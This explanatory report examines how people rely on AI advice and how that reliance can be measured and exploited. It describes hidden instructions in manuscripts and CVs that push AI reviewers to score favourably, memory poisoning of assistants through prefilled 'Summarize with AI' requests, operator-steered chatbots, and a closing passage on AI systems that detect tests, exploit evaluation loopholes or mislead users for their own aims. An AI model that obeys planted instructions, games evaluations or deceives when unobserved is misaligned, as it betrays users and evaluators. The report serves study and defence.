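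Lin warns that AI-assisted review can also inherit a bias towards prestigious people and institutions. She tests for it in the same way, by changing only the name of the university on an application and comparing the scores.

### Manuscripts with hidden instructions

These biases are all unintended, but once authors expect an AI to judge their work, some will try to influence it. In July 2025 Lin found 18 manuscripts on a public preprint server with hidden instructions for an AI to review them favourably. The true number was probably higher, because authors could include an instruction in the version a conference reviewed and remove it before making the paper public.

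One author planned to withdraw the paper. Others defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions all favoured the author. A genuine trap would reveal a reviewer's use of AI but would not improve the paper's chances.

Li and colleagues tested how well such instructions work by hiding one in papers that an LLM had scored below 8 out of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden instruction raised the scores of 76% of these papers, and 71% reached at least 8. With GPT-5.4, scores rose for about 10% of papers, and fewer than 2% reached 8. Some of GPT-5.4's increases may not be due to the instruction, since any change to a file can slightly alter an LLM's score.

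Newer models were not always more resistant. Among OpenAI's models, the share of papers with higher scores fell from 68% for GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to about 10% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as GPT-5.4. But three Google models released between June 2025 and May 2026 were all about equally easy to influence. A foundation therefore has to test the model it uses rather than assume that an update has solved the problem. These tests used only simple instructions, and someone who knew which model the foundation used could try many versions of an instruction until one worked.

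Complete review systems have the same weakness. Teo and colleagues added hidden text to 50 rejected papers and tested four systems, and the average score rose in all four. Their own system detected the text in eight papers and usually treated it as a serious ethical violation. Its average score rose by only 0.26 points, but this may combine sharp falls for those eight papers with a larger average rise for the rest. For example, if the eight had each lost four points, the other 42 would have gained about 1.1 points on average.

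Catching 8 of 50 might still deter applicants if the penalty is severe. ICLR now classes hidden instructions to an AI as research misconduct. But an applicant who expects to fail anyway has little to lose, especially if the only penalty is rejection.

### How ICML caught reviewers

ICML exploited the same weakness to find reviewers who were breaking the ban. It added text to the papers that people would not normally see but that would leave a recognisable trace in a review written by an LLM. The text did not benefit the author, so it was the sort of trap Lin would accept as genuine.

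*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers inspected every case by hand, deleted the reviews, and removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. Reviewing was a condition of submitting their own work for 398 of the 506, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. Some of their co-authors probably knew nothing about the LLM use.

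False accusations are a serious danger with penalties like these. Ordinary detectors of AI-written text often flag reviews that a person wrote and an LLM only polished, so ICML did not use them. Agarwal and colleagues report a 1 in 10,000 chance that their method would wrongly flag even one of all the reviews under the ban.

The trap missed many more people than it caught. It caught 506 reviewers, about 5% of those working under the ban, whereas 22.5% admitted in the survey to using an LLM. It could catch only reviewers who gave the paper to an LLM and used the output with little change. Reviewers who rewrote the LLM's criticisms in their own words would go unnoticed, although they had delegated just as much of their judgement. The method may also become less useful as reviewers learn about it or as LLMs get better at ignoring hidden text.

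NeurIPS used a similar trap later in 2026, but it misled a human reviewer. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after finding the same thing in a second paper. Auer thinks such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews copied from an AI.

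A foundation could reasonably choose to set a trap or not. If it does, it should warn its reviewers beforehand that it might, even though careful rule-breakers can then avoid the trap. Without a warning, an honest reviewer may punish an innocent applicant. The survey suggests that the foundation should also look at how much it asks reviewers to do, since overloaded reviewers often gave their workload as the reason they used an LLM.

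### Hiring

An employer who has an AI screen job applications faces the same problems with fewer safeguards. Lin mentions that applicants have already hidden instructions in their CVs to influence screening software. A conference paper has several reviewers, so one bad review may not get it rejected, but an employer may reject a CV that only one AI has judged. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, so researchers could study them, while a rejected candidate rarely learns what score she got or why.

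Like the officer with her filter, the employer never finds out which candidates it was wrong to reject. But before relying on the system, it can run the tests above on old applications by swapping their order, padding the text, having an AI rewrite it, and changing only the candidate's name or university. If any of these changes affects who gets an interview, the software is selecting for something other than the ability to do the job.

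## Telling whether people have stopped judging for themselves

Suppose the grants officer has used the AI for a year, accepts nearly all of its recommendations, and says she still makes up her own mind. Her signature on a decision doesn't show whether that is true. The foundation could measure how much the AI's advice changes her judgments, count how often she overrules it, ask her how much she relies on it, or study her conversations with it. Each of these methods would miss some of the ways she might have stopped judging for herself.

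### How far advice moves an estimate

Psychologists who study advice usually ask someone for an estimate, show her an adviser's estimate and let her revise her own. They then calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Say the officer scores an application at 40 out of 100, the AI gives it 100, and she settles on 85. The weight of advice is (85 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way to the AI's score. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own score and 1 if she had adopted the AI's.

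A high weight isn't necessarily a bad sign. If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither of them tends to score too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the AI a weight of

*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²),

where *s* is the typical size of her errors and *a* the typical size of the AI's. If her errors are twice as large, the best weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, so at 0.75 she would be relying on the AI slightly too little. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5.

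An average can hide how often people defer to advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a conference poster, reports an average weight of advice of 0.43 in two investment experiments. That average could come from people who always move 43% of the way to the advice, or from people who adopt it completely 43% of the time and otherwise ignore it. Researchers need to look at individual answers too, to tell whether people are weighing the advice or simply accepting or dismissing it.

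The measure also works poorly when the two estimates are close. If the officer's first estimate is 40, the AI's is 42 and she settles on 43, the weight is 1.5, although she has barely changed her estimate. If both estimates are 40, the formula divides by zero.

Its biggest drawback for office work is that it needs a first estimate. The officer has no opinion on most applications until she has seen the AI's ranking. If a researcher asks her for one beforehand, she has to think about the application, which may make her less dependent on the AI than usual.

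### Why overrides are hard to read

A foundation can more easily count how often the officer rejects the AI's recommendations. Suppose it finds that she overruled 10 out of 200 yes-or-no recommendations. That could describe any of these officers:

| | AI's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she overturns | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer, good AI | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
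| Officer who overrules at random, good AI | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Officer who overrules at random, poor AI | 60 | 3 | 7 | 64 |

The figures for random overruling are averages. All three officers have an override rate of 5%, but the first catches every mistake and the other two do no better than chance. To tell them apart, the foundation has to count separately how often each officer follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice. It can do that only for cases where it knows the answer, which is why the chatbot experiments used puzzles and film trivia.

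Combining the results of right and wrong advice can also make a strong influence look weak. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. If the two groups were the same size, someone who combined them would see a fall of about 5 points and might conclude that the chatbot hardly mattered.

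Overruling an AI is not in itself evidence of good judgement. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations between private investors and an AI adviser in 2024. Investors who intervened more had portfolios that did worse for the risk they took. Over two quarters, each extra message was associated with a 2.1% fall in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, and naming a particular share was associated with a 9.5% fall. The portfolios investors bought also had lower ratios than the ones they passed over.

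Those investors chose how much to intervene, so the study doesn't prove that intervening caused the poor results. People who send many messages may want riskier investments, and two quarters is a short time to judge a portfolio. But a company that measured independent thought by how often people intervened would have rated the investors whose portfolios did worst as the most independent.

People can also override an AI's advice and still be influenced by it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people, whose confidence fell when advice that supposedly came from an AI contradicted them. It fell further among those who rejected the advice, yet a count of overrides would treat them as unaffected. Their doubt may have been healthy if it led them to look again, or harmful if they were right and became less willing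 to say so. Because participants chose whether to reject the advice, rejecting it may not have caused the extra loss of confidence.

Reliance can also change with experience, which a single session can't show. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed people's use of advice over several days. They used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, but this difference was large at first and then faded. A foundation that tested its officers in the first week might therefore find them more wary of an inaccurate AI than they would be a month later.

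### Distrusting an AI and following it

The officer might say that she doesn't trust AI, and her employer might find this reassuring. Several experiments suggest that it shouldn't.

The most recent experiments are three investment studies with more than 1,250 people, run by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London. They published the results in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in November 2026. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made a provisional investment, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. Their choices could win or lose them real money.

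In all three experiments, people followed AI advice about as much as human advice. In one experiment, which also measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but were no less responsive to AI advice.

Musso's earlier poster gives more detail on two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. On a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for an AI adviser, 50 indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, the average was 56.78, so the typical participant only mildly preferred humans. Musso (2024), in a published abstract with the same main title, concludes that preferring an adviser and using its advice are independent. This is slightly overstated, because people with strong preferences did take more of their preferred adviser's advice, but a mild dislike of AI seems to offer very little protection.

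Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but this preference did not predict whether or how they used the advice. *Algorithm aversion* means preferring human advice even when an algorithm's is more accurate. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* notes that there is little evidence of it in experiments where people revise an estimate after receiving advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, even found a preference for algorithms across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks.

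Musso and Kappes suggest that people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the particular advice it gives. Someone who worries about what AI does to jobs, for example, may still find its suggestion about an index fund sensible, and it would then be odd to reject it. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's advice was good, so their participants may have been right to follow it.

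Distrust did affect which adviser people wanted, and outside a laboratory it may keep them from consulting an AI at all. They could therefore be less influenced by AI overall, even if each piece of advice they see affects them as much as it would anyone else. The officer doesn't have that protection, because her employer chose the software and the recommendation is on her screen before she opens the file.

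An earlier finding in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) seems to conflict with this. In the experiment, people who copied more of an AI's mistakes also rated it as more helpful and accurate (correlations of about 0.55) and had more confidence in medical AI generally. But they gave these ratings after the task. Someone who hadn't noticed the mistakes would both copy them and think well of the AI, so the correlation doesn't show that trust came first.

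### Asking people whether they still think

The best-known survey on this subject is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research. In it, 319 people who used AI in office work gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

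This pattern could mean that trust in AI makes people careless. It could also mean that people sensibly check less when the AI is reliable, as they would with a good spellchecker. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it didn't measure whether the AI's work was right or whether people would have noticed mistakes.

People also have trouble reporting that they have stopped thinking about something, because they are more likely to remember checking a figure than to notice an objection they didn't think of. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, most participants denied being influenced, even though the researchers could measure the effect. Someone who relies on an AI may also have lowered her standard for checking, so that reading its answer twice now seems thorough.

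People also describe themselves more favourably than they describe others. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people think others rely on AI for communication much more than they themselves do. If a typical group of people say that they use AI for 20% of their messages and that others use it for 50%, both figures can't be right. They may be underreporting their own use, exaggerating other people's, or both.

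Surveys work better for questions about specific behaviour. The ICML reviewers, for example, admitted to much more forbidden LLM use than the organisers' trap had caught. "Did you read the application before you saw the AI's score?" is a better question than "Do you think critically about the AI's advice?", though an officer whose job depends on the answer may not answer honestly.

### What conversation logs can show

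Logs avoid the problems of memory and embarrassment because they record what people typed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), the largest study of this kind, analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

One study examined whether using an AI could leave people *situationally disempowered*, which means that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly persuade him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure him into ranking economic needs above conservation when he had ranked conservation higher. Or he could understand the facts and value the forest but, because he is short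 of time, submit a public comment written by the AI that doesn't reflect his views.

The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to do each of these things:

- *Reality distortion* could lead the user to false beliefs. In some conversations, the AI endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".
- *Value judgement distortion* occurs when the user hands moral judgements to the AI. It might declare a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and say what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cares about.
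- *Action distortion* occurs when the user hands over decisions or actions that should express his values. Some people had the AI write whole series of romantic messages, complete with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and seem to have sent them unchanged.

The researchers couldn't read 1.5 million private conversations themselves and had promised not to look at user data without permission, so they used Clio, a tool in which language models label conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They used it to rate how severe each kind of potential was and to look for things that might make it worse, such as a user being in crisis, or calling the AI "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions.

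Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on the share of conversations about code. If a tenth of conversations were about personal matters and included every severe case, the rate among them would be ten times the overall rate.

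At such low rates, small labelling errors matter a great deal. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is severe and the AI flags all of these, but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. About half of its flags would be wrong. The AI could also miss severe cases. The rates are therefore best taken as rough orders of magnitude.

The researchers also studied conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than usual. Developers use people's ratings to train AI, so they could train it to do more of what people rate highly. The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and they record how those users felt about an answer at the time. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later came back and expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

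Moderate or severe cases became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new Claude models around then, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues do not claim that the models caused the increase. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the AI with more personal matters.

The logs rarely show whether a user sent the message, what his sister told him about it, or whether he had already decided to end the relationship and wanted help with the wording. Even with a complete record of his actions, a researcher would need to know his values to say that he had acted against them. Because of privacy limits, the study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track whether someone came to rely on AI more over a year. It therefore mainly measured the potential for harm,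 although it found some people who had acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed.

The study's low rates don't contradict the chatbot experiments, in which people often followed wrong answers, because the two measure different things. If an officer asked for a ranking and signed what came back, the log would be short, polite and ordinary. Sharma, McCain and colleagues say that deference is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. Their study is good evidence that the worst cases are a small share of conversations, but it gives little indication of how often people accept an AI's answer without thinking.

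### When the AI's errors become the person's own

All of these methods look at what people do while they have the AI. Its influence may also remain when they work without it.

Vicente and Matute tested whether people judge for themselves when an AI gives them an answer. Participants saw images of supposed tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a label from a fictitious AI above each image. The label was right on 50 of the 60 images and wrong on the other ten, which were all the images with a 40/60 colour split in one particular direction. In the first experiment, with 169 students, people with the AI got an average of 2.21 of those ten images wrong, compared with 0.69 for people without it. Errors among people with the AI varied so much that some must have followed the wrong labels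 often and many hardly ever.

In the second experiment, with 199 people, everyone then classified 25 more images without the AI. Those who had used it went on making its mistakes. They had learned the task only minutes before they used the AI, so they may have treated its labels as part of their training. An experienced doctor might learn less from a wrong label, but a trainee might well learn as much. The experiment also did not test whether the effect would last until the following week.

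*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that people's first answers can shift while they are still using an AI. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people classified 53% of all the arrays that way. An image-recognition system trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, classifying 65% of new arrays as more sad.

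Other participants then did the task with this system. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. Over time, their first answers also shifted towards sad. Before using the system, they had called 49.9% of arrays sad. In the first block of trials with it, they called 50.7% sad before seeing its answer, and by the last block 61.4%. Participants often didn't realise how much the system was affecting them.

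People who worked with other people's answers instead of the system's did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased to begin with. The system's reputation also seems to have mattered, since the system influenced participants less when the researchers told them that its answers came from a human.

This is a serious problem for the weight of advice. Suppose the officer would have scored an application at 40 before she used the AI. After a year of using it, her first estimate is 80. The AI says 100 and she settles on 90. The weight of advice is 0.5, lower than the 0.75 in the earlier example, so she seems to have become more independent. Measured from her original 40, it would be 0.83. As she absorbs the AI's standards, her first estimates move closer to its scores, and its advice has less left to change.

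Lasting effects can be good or bad. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British research organisation, describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a crime and then answered misleading questions about it. When an AI chatbot asked the questions, more than a third reported false memories. They still had them a week later and felt more confident about them. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* reports that conversations with a purpose-built chatbot produced a lasting shift away from mistaken beliefs about money. Glickman and Sharot likewise found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate system. If the officer's unaided scores come to resemble the AI's, only the projects' outcomes can show whether she has picked up its bias or learned something from it.

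### Losing the skill

A person can also get worse at a task because she no longer practises it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious areas on the video during bowel examinations. The AI was an image-recognition system, not an LLM. In the three months before it was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI.

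The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study compared two periods, and more than the doctors' skill may have changed between them. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or seen patients with fewer growths. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier one. If they had lost skill but the AI made up for it, the rate with AI should not have been lower, so something else probably contributed.

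These doctors had also built up their skill over thousands of examinations, and three months is a short time in which to lose it. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention because they were used to a machine alerting them. A hospital would need to know which had happened, because a reminder might reduce inattention, while a lost skill needs retraining.

Evidence about writing is weaker. The Evidence-Based Investor describes a study that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays alone, with a search engine or with ChatGPT. Those who had used ChatGPT for three sessions still showed weaker connectivity between brain regions when they wrote a fourth essay without it. The fourth session included only a small subsample, and in a commentary, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's statistical power and missing test statistics. Weaker connectivity also doesn't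 mean a worse essay. People who had written three essays unaided had more practice at doing so, so the ChatGPT users may have failed to gain something rather than lost it.

Not every lost skill matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues point out that people with satellite navigation have lost little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The officer could likewise forget how to format a reference list without harm. But she still needs to be able to recognise a good application so that she can notice when the AI is wrong.

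The foundation could test her by having her assess a set of old applications without the AI before the system is introduced and a different set, also without it, a year later. It would then compare her assessments with how the projects turned out. Testing one person this way would be impractical, because if her accuracy had fallen from 70% to 60%, she would need to assess about 350 applications each time for the foundation to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A foundation with ten officers could give each of them 35 applications each time and learn whether its staff as a whole were getting worse, but not which officers were.

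## When dependence can be used to manipulate people

Suppose a university wants more of its researchers' applications on the officer's shortlist, and it pays the company that runs her ranking software to move them up. She sees the same kind of list as before. The projects on it look respectable, because the university has plenty of respectable projects. The arrangement can continue as long as four conditions hold:

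- Someone with an interest in the outcome can influence the AI.
- The officer acts on the AI's output without an independent check.
- She can't see the influence.
- The AI stays reliable enough on everything else that she keeps using it.

An operator can steer an AI's recommendations only so often before the user stops trusting the AI. Suppose she would stop using it if more than 10% of its recommendations turned out to be wrong, and 5% are wrong without any interference. The operator could spoil another 5%, or 10 recommendations in 200, and she would keep using it. If a better model cut the unintended errors to 1%, the operator could spoil 18 in 200. A more accurate AI therefore leaves more room for steering if she judges it by its overall record. Steered recommendations that look reasonable to her don't count toward the 10%.

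### People who write what the AI reads

Anyone whose text reaches an AI can try to steer it, as the researchers who hid instructions in their manuscripts did. Businesses try it too. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that they had reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different attempts to plant a recommendation in people's AI assistants. The attempts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

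Many assistants now remember what users tell them, and some companies have tried to add their own instructions to that memory. Typically, a company's web page had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this *AI recommendation poisoning*. In its hypothetical example, a chief financial officer clicks such a button on a blog and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button for a contract worth millions.

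If the trick works, it meets the conditions well. The company has an obvious interest, the user has forgotten the click, and the assistant remains as good as ever at everything else. But Microsoft counted only attempts, and doesn't report how many people received a biased recommendation or acted on one. Success varied between assistants and over time, and several tricks that people had reported earlier no longer worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot. All the companies were real businesses, including a security firm. Ready-made tools let a website add such a button with little effort, so the method could spread even if it rarely worked. It affects only people who click, and they can usually find the planted sentence in their assistant's memory settings if they think to look.

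Governments can try to reach everyone at once by filling the web with articles for AI to read. The American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, on *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (August 2026). They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had recently spread. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot pointed out the false claim. Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time.

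They also failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a chatbot as failing if it repeated a false story or left it unchallenged, but counted a search engine as failing only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. A user might still open a misleading link on a page that passed, so the comparison probably understates the chatbots' advantage. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries still debunked most of the stories, but those from Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

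The test is reassuring about prominent lies, which journalists work hard to refute, but it is weaker evidence about small commercial ones. One of the planted instructions that Microsoft found presented a company as the leading platform for event planning, a claim that nobody fact-checks.

The questions were also all in English. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which AI models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its country's press may therefore influence what AI learns in that language, even unintentionally.

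### Changing Grok's instructions

An operator writes the AI's standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, so it can influence the AI's answers without planting anything on a web page. Most users never read these instructions. The best-documented case is Grok, X's chatbot. Elon Musk's company xAI trains and runs Grok, so it is both developer and operator.

In May 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the cause was an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a single employee made the change. xAI reversed it and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's system prompts for public review.

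Other changes followed complaints from Musk. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and its answer changed to low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In July 2025 Grok received new instructions to assume that some media information is biased, and users soon noticed a shift to the right, Fortune (2025) reported.

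On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had brought back old instructions, including one not to worry about offending politically correct people and one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours.

The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. The Decoder notes that Grok still leaned left on social topics, and FlowingData (2025) quotes the Times as finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left. So a few sentences of instruction changed what Grok told people, though not always in the direction its owner wanted. A version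 of Grok for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, and this also suggests that the instructions were responsible.

Grok's answers have continued to change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares the release available in February 2026 with the one available in July. The earlier release rarely took a position on abortion when first asked, and the positions the two releases did take differed considerably. The audit cannot show why Grok changed.

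Grok meets the first condition better than any other case, since its owner has strong political views and can change its instructions overnight. It meets the other conditions less well. Musk announced some of the changes himself, and Grok posts many of its answers in public, where critics can quote them. Its users also don't simply defer to it. *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*, an opinion article in The Strategist, describes people posting Grok's answers in triumph when it agrees with them and accusing it of bias when it doesn't. The article gives no figures for how often this happens, but it is what one would expect from people who already have an opinion. None of the audits measured whether Grok changed anyone's mind.

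### Paid recommendations

People have weaker opinions about which book or headset to buy, so an AI may be able to steer these choices more easily. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Participants later said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

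| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

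The last column shows what share of the books each participant named were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

Listing sponsored books first had little effect, but having the chatbot argue for them had a large one. The warning and labels reduced that effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant.

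The chatbot designed to hide its persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 18 percentage points over the search page, less than half the 39-point increase from open persuasion. But only 14.6% of its users reported any bias. The published figures imply that about 12% of people using the search page did too (2.9% divided by the 24.4% accuracy of those who reported bias), so a company relying on complaints could hardly tell the two apart.

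The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but it doesn't show that participants ended up worse off. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were on average as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After they learned what had happened, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Real sponsors don't choose products at random, because a company gains most from promoting something that buyers would otherwise pass over, and those buyers may well end up worse off.

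OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to several other countries, including Britain and Japan, by August. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements never influence answers and are always separate and labelled. If it keeps that promise, its advertisements should work more like the sponsored listings in the book experiment than like the persuasive chatbot. The promise is hard for users to check, because an answer that favours an advertiser can look the same as one that doesn't. OpenAI also says that the advertisements have not affected measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence that answers remain independent, because participants in the book experiment were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot, including those that steered them, than with the search page.

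### When someone tells an AI to mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how far an operator could push an AI's users towards false beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue either for it or against it. A separate fact-checking AI rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Average belief changed as follows:

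| AI | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Misleading people did not reduce their trust in the AI either. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for a theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. This matters for the fourth condition because an AI that misleads people may not need a good record elsewhere to keep their trust, at least for the length of a conversation, since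 they have no way to check its claims during it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two thirds, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations and often argued against it instead. When it did promote a theory, it still had some success by choosing true but misleading statements, like the seller whose summaries report only the easy test.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to promote it, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build an AI that resists an operator's instruction to deceive, but an operator who wants to deceive people can choose a different model.

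Two other results suggest that the harm is limited. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Some participants were also asked to write a social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to post in support of it, while hearing the case for it had little effect on what they would post. But the correction worked on people who had just learned that the AI had misled them, and a real operator would not tell them. People who keep a new belief to themselves are also less likely to meet someone who corrects it.

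All the participants were unsure to begin with, so the results may not apply to people with firm views. Those who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, but frequent AI users were harder to sway. So trusting AI, rather than using it often, may make people easier to mislead, although the researchers didn't assign either at random.

### Developers, and an AI with aims of its own

A developer could steer an AI through its training instead of its instructions. This would be harder to expose, because there would be no written instruction for an employee to leak or the company to publish. Researchers could see only that the AI answers differently, and the 2026 audit of Grok could establish no more than that. The clearest evidence that a developer can influence what people believe comes from a benign case, in which OpenAI released a model that mostly refused to promote conspiracy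 theories.

Some researchers also worry that an AI could steer people for its own ends. They argue that training might give a system an aim its developer didn't intend. If people who relied on the system stood in the way of that aim, it could pursue the aim by giving them slightly misleading answers. This could happen without any outside party influencing the system, and the system would have a reason to answer honestly whenever it might be under test.

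The evidence supports only part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. This makes it harder to rule out that an AI behaves well only when tested, but it does not show that any AI has tried to steer the people who depend on it. Each case of deliberate steering described above had a company, an owner, a government or a researcher behind it.

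### One AI with many users

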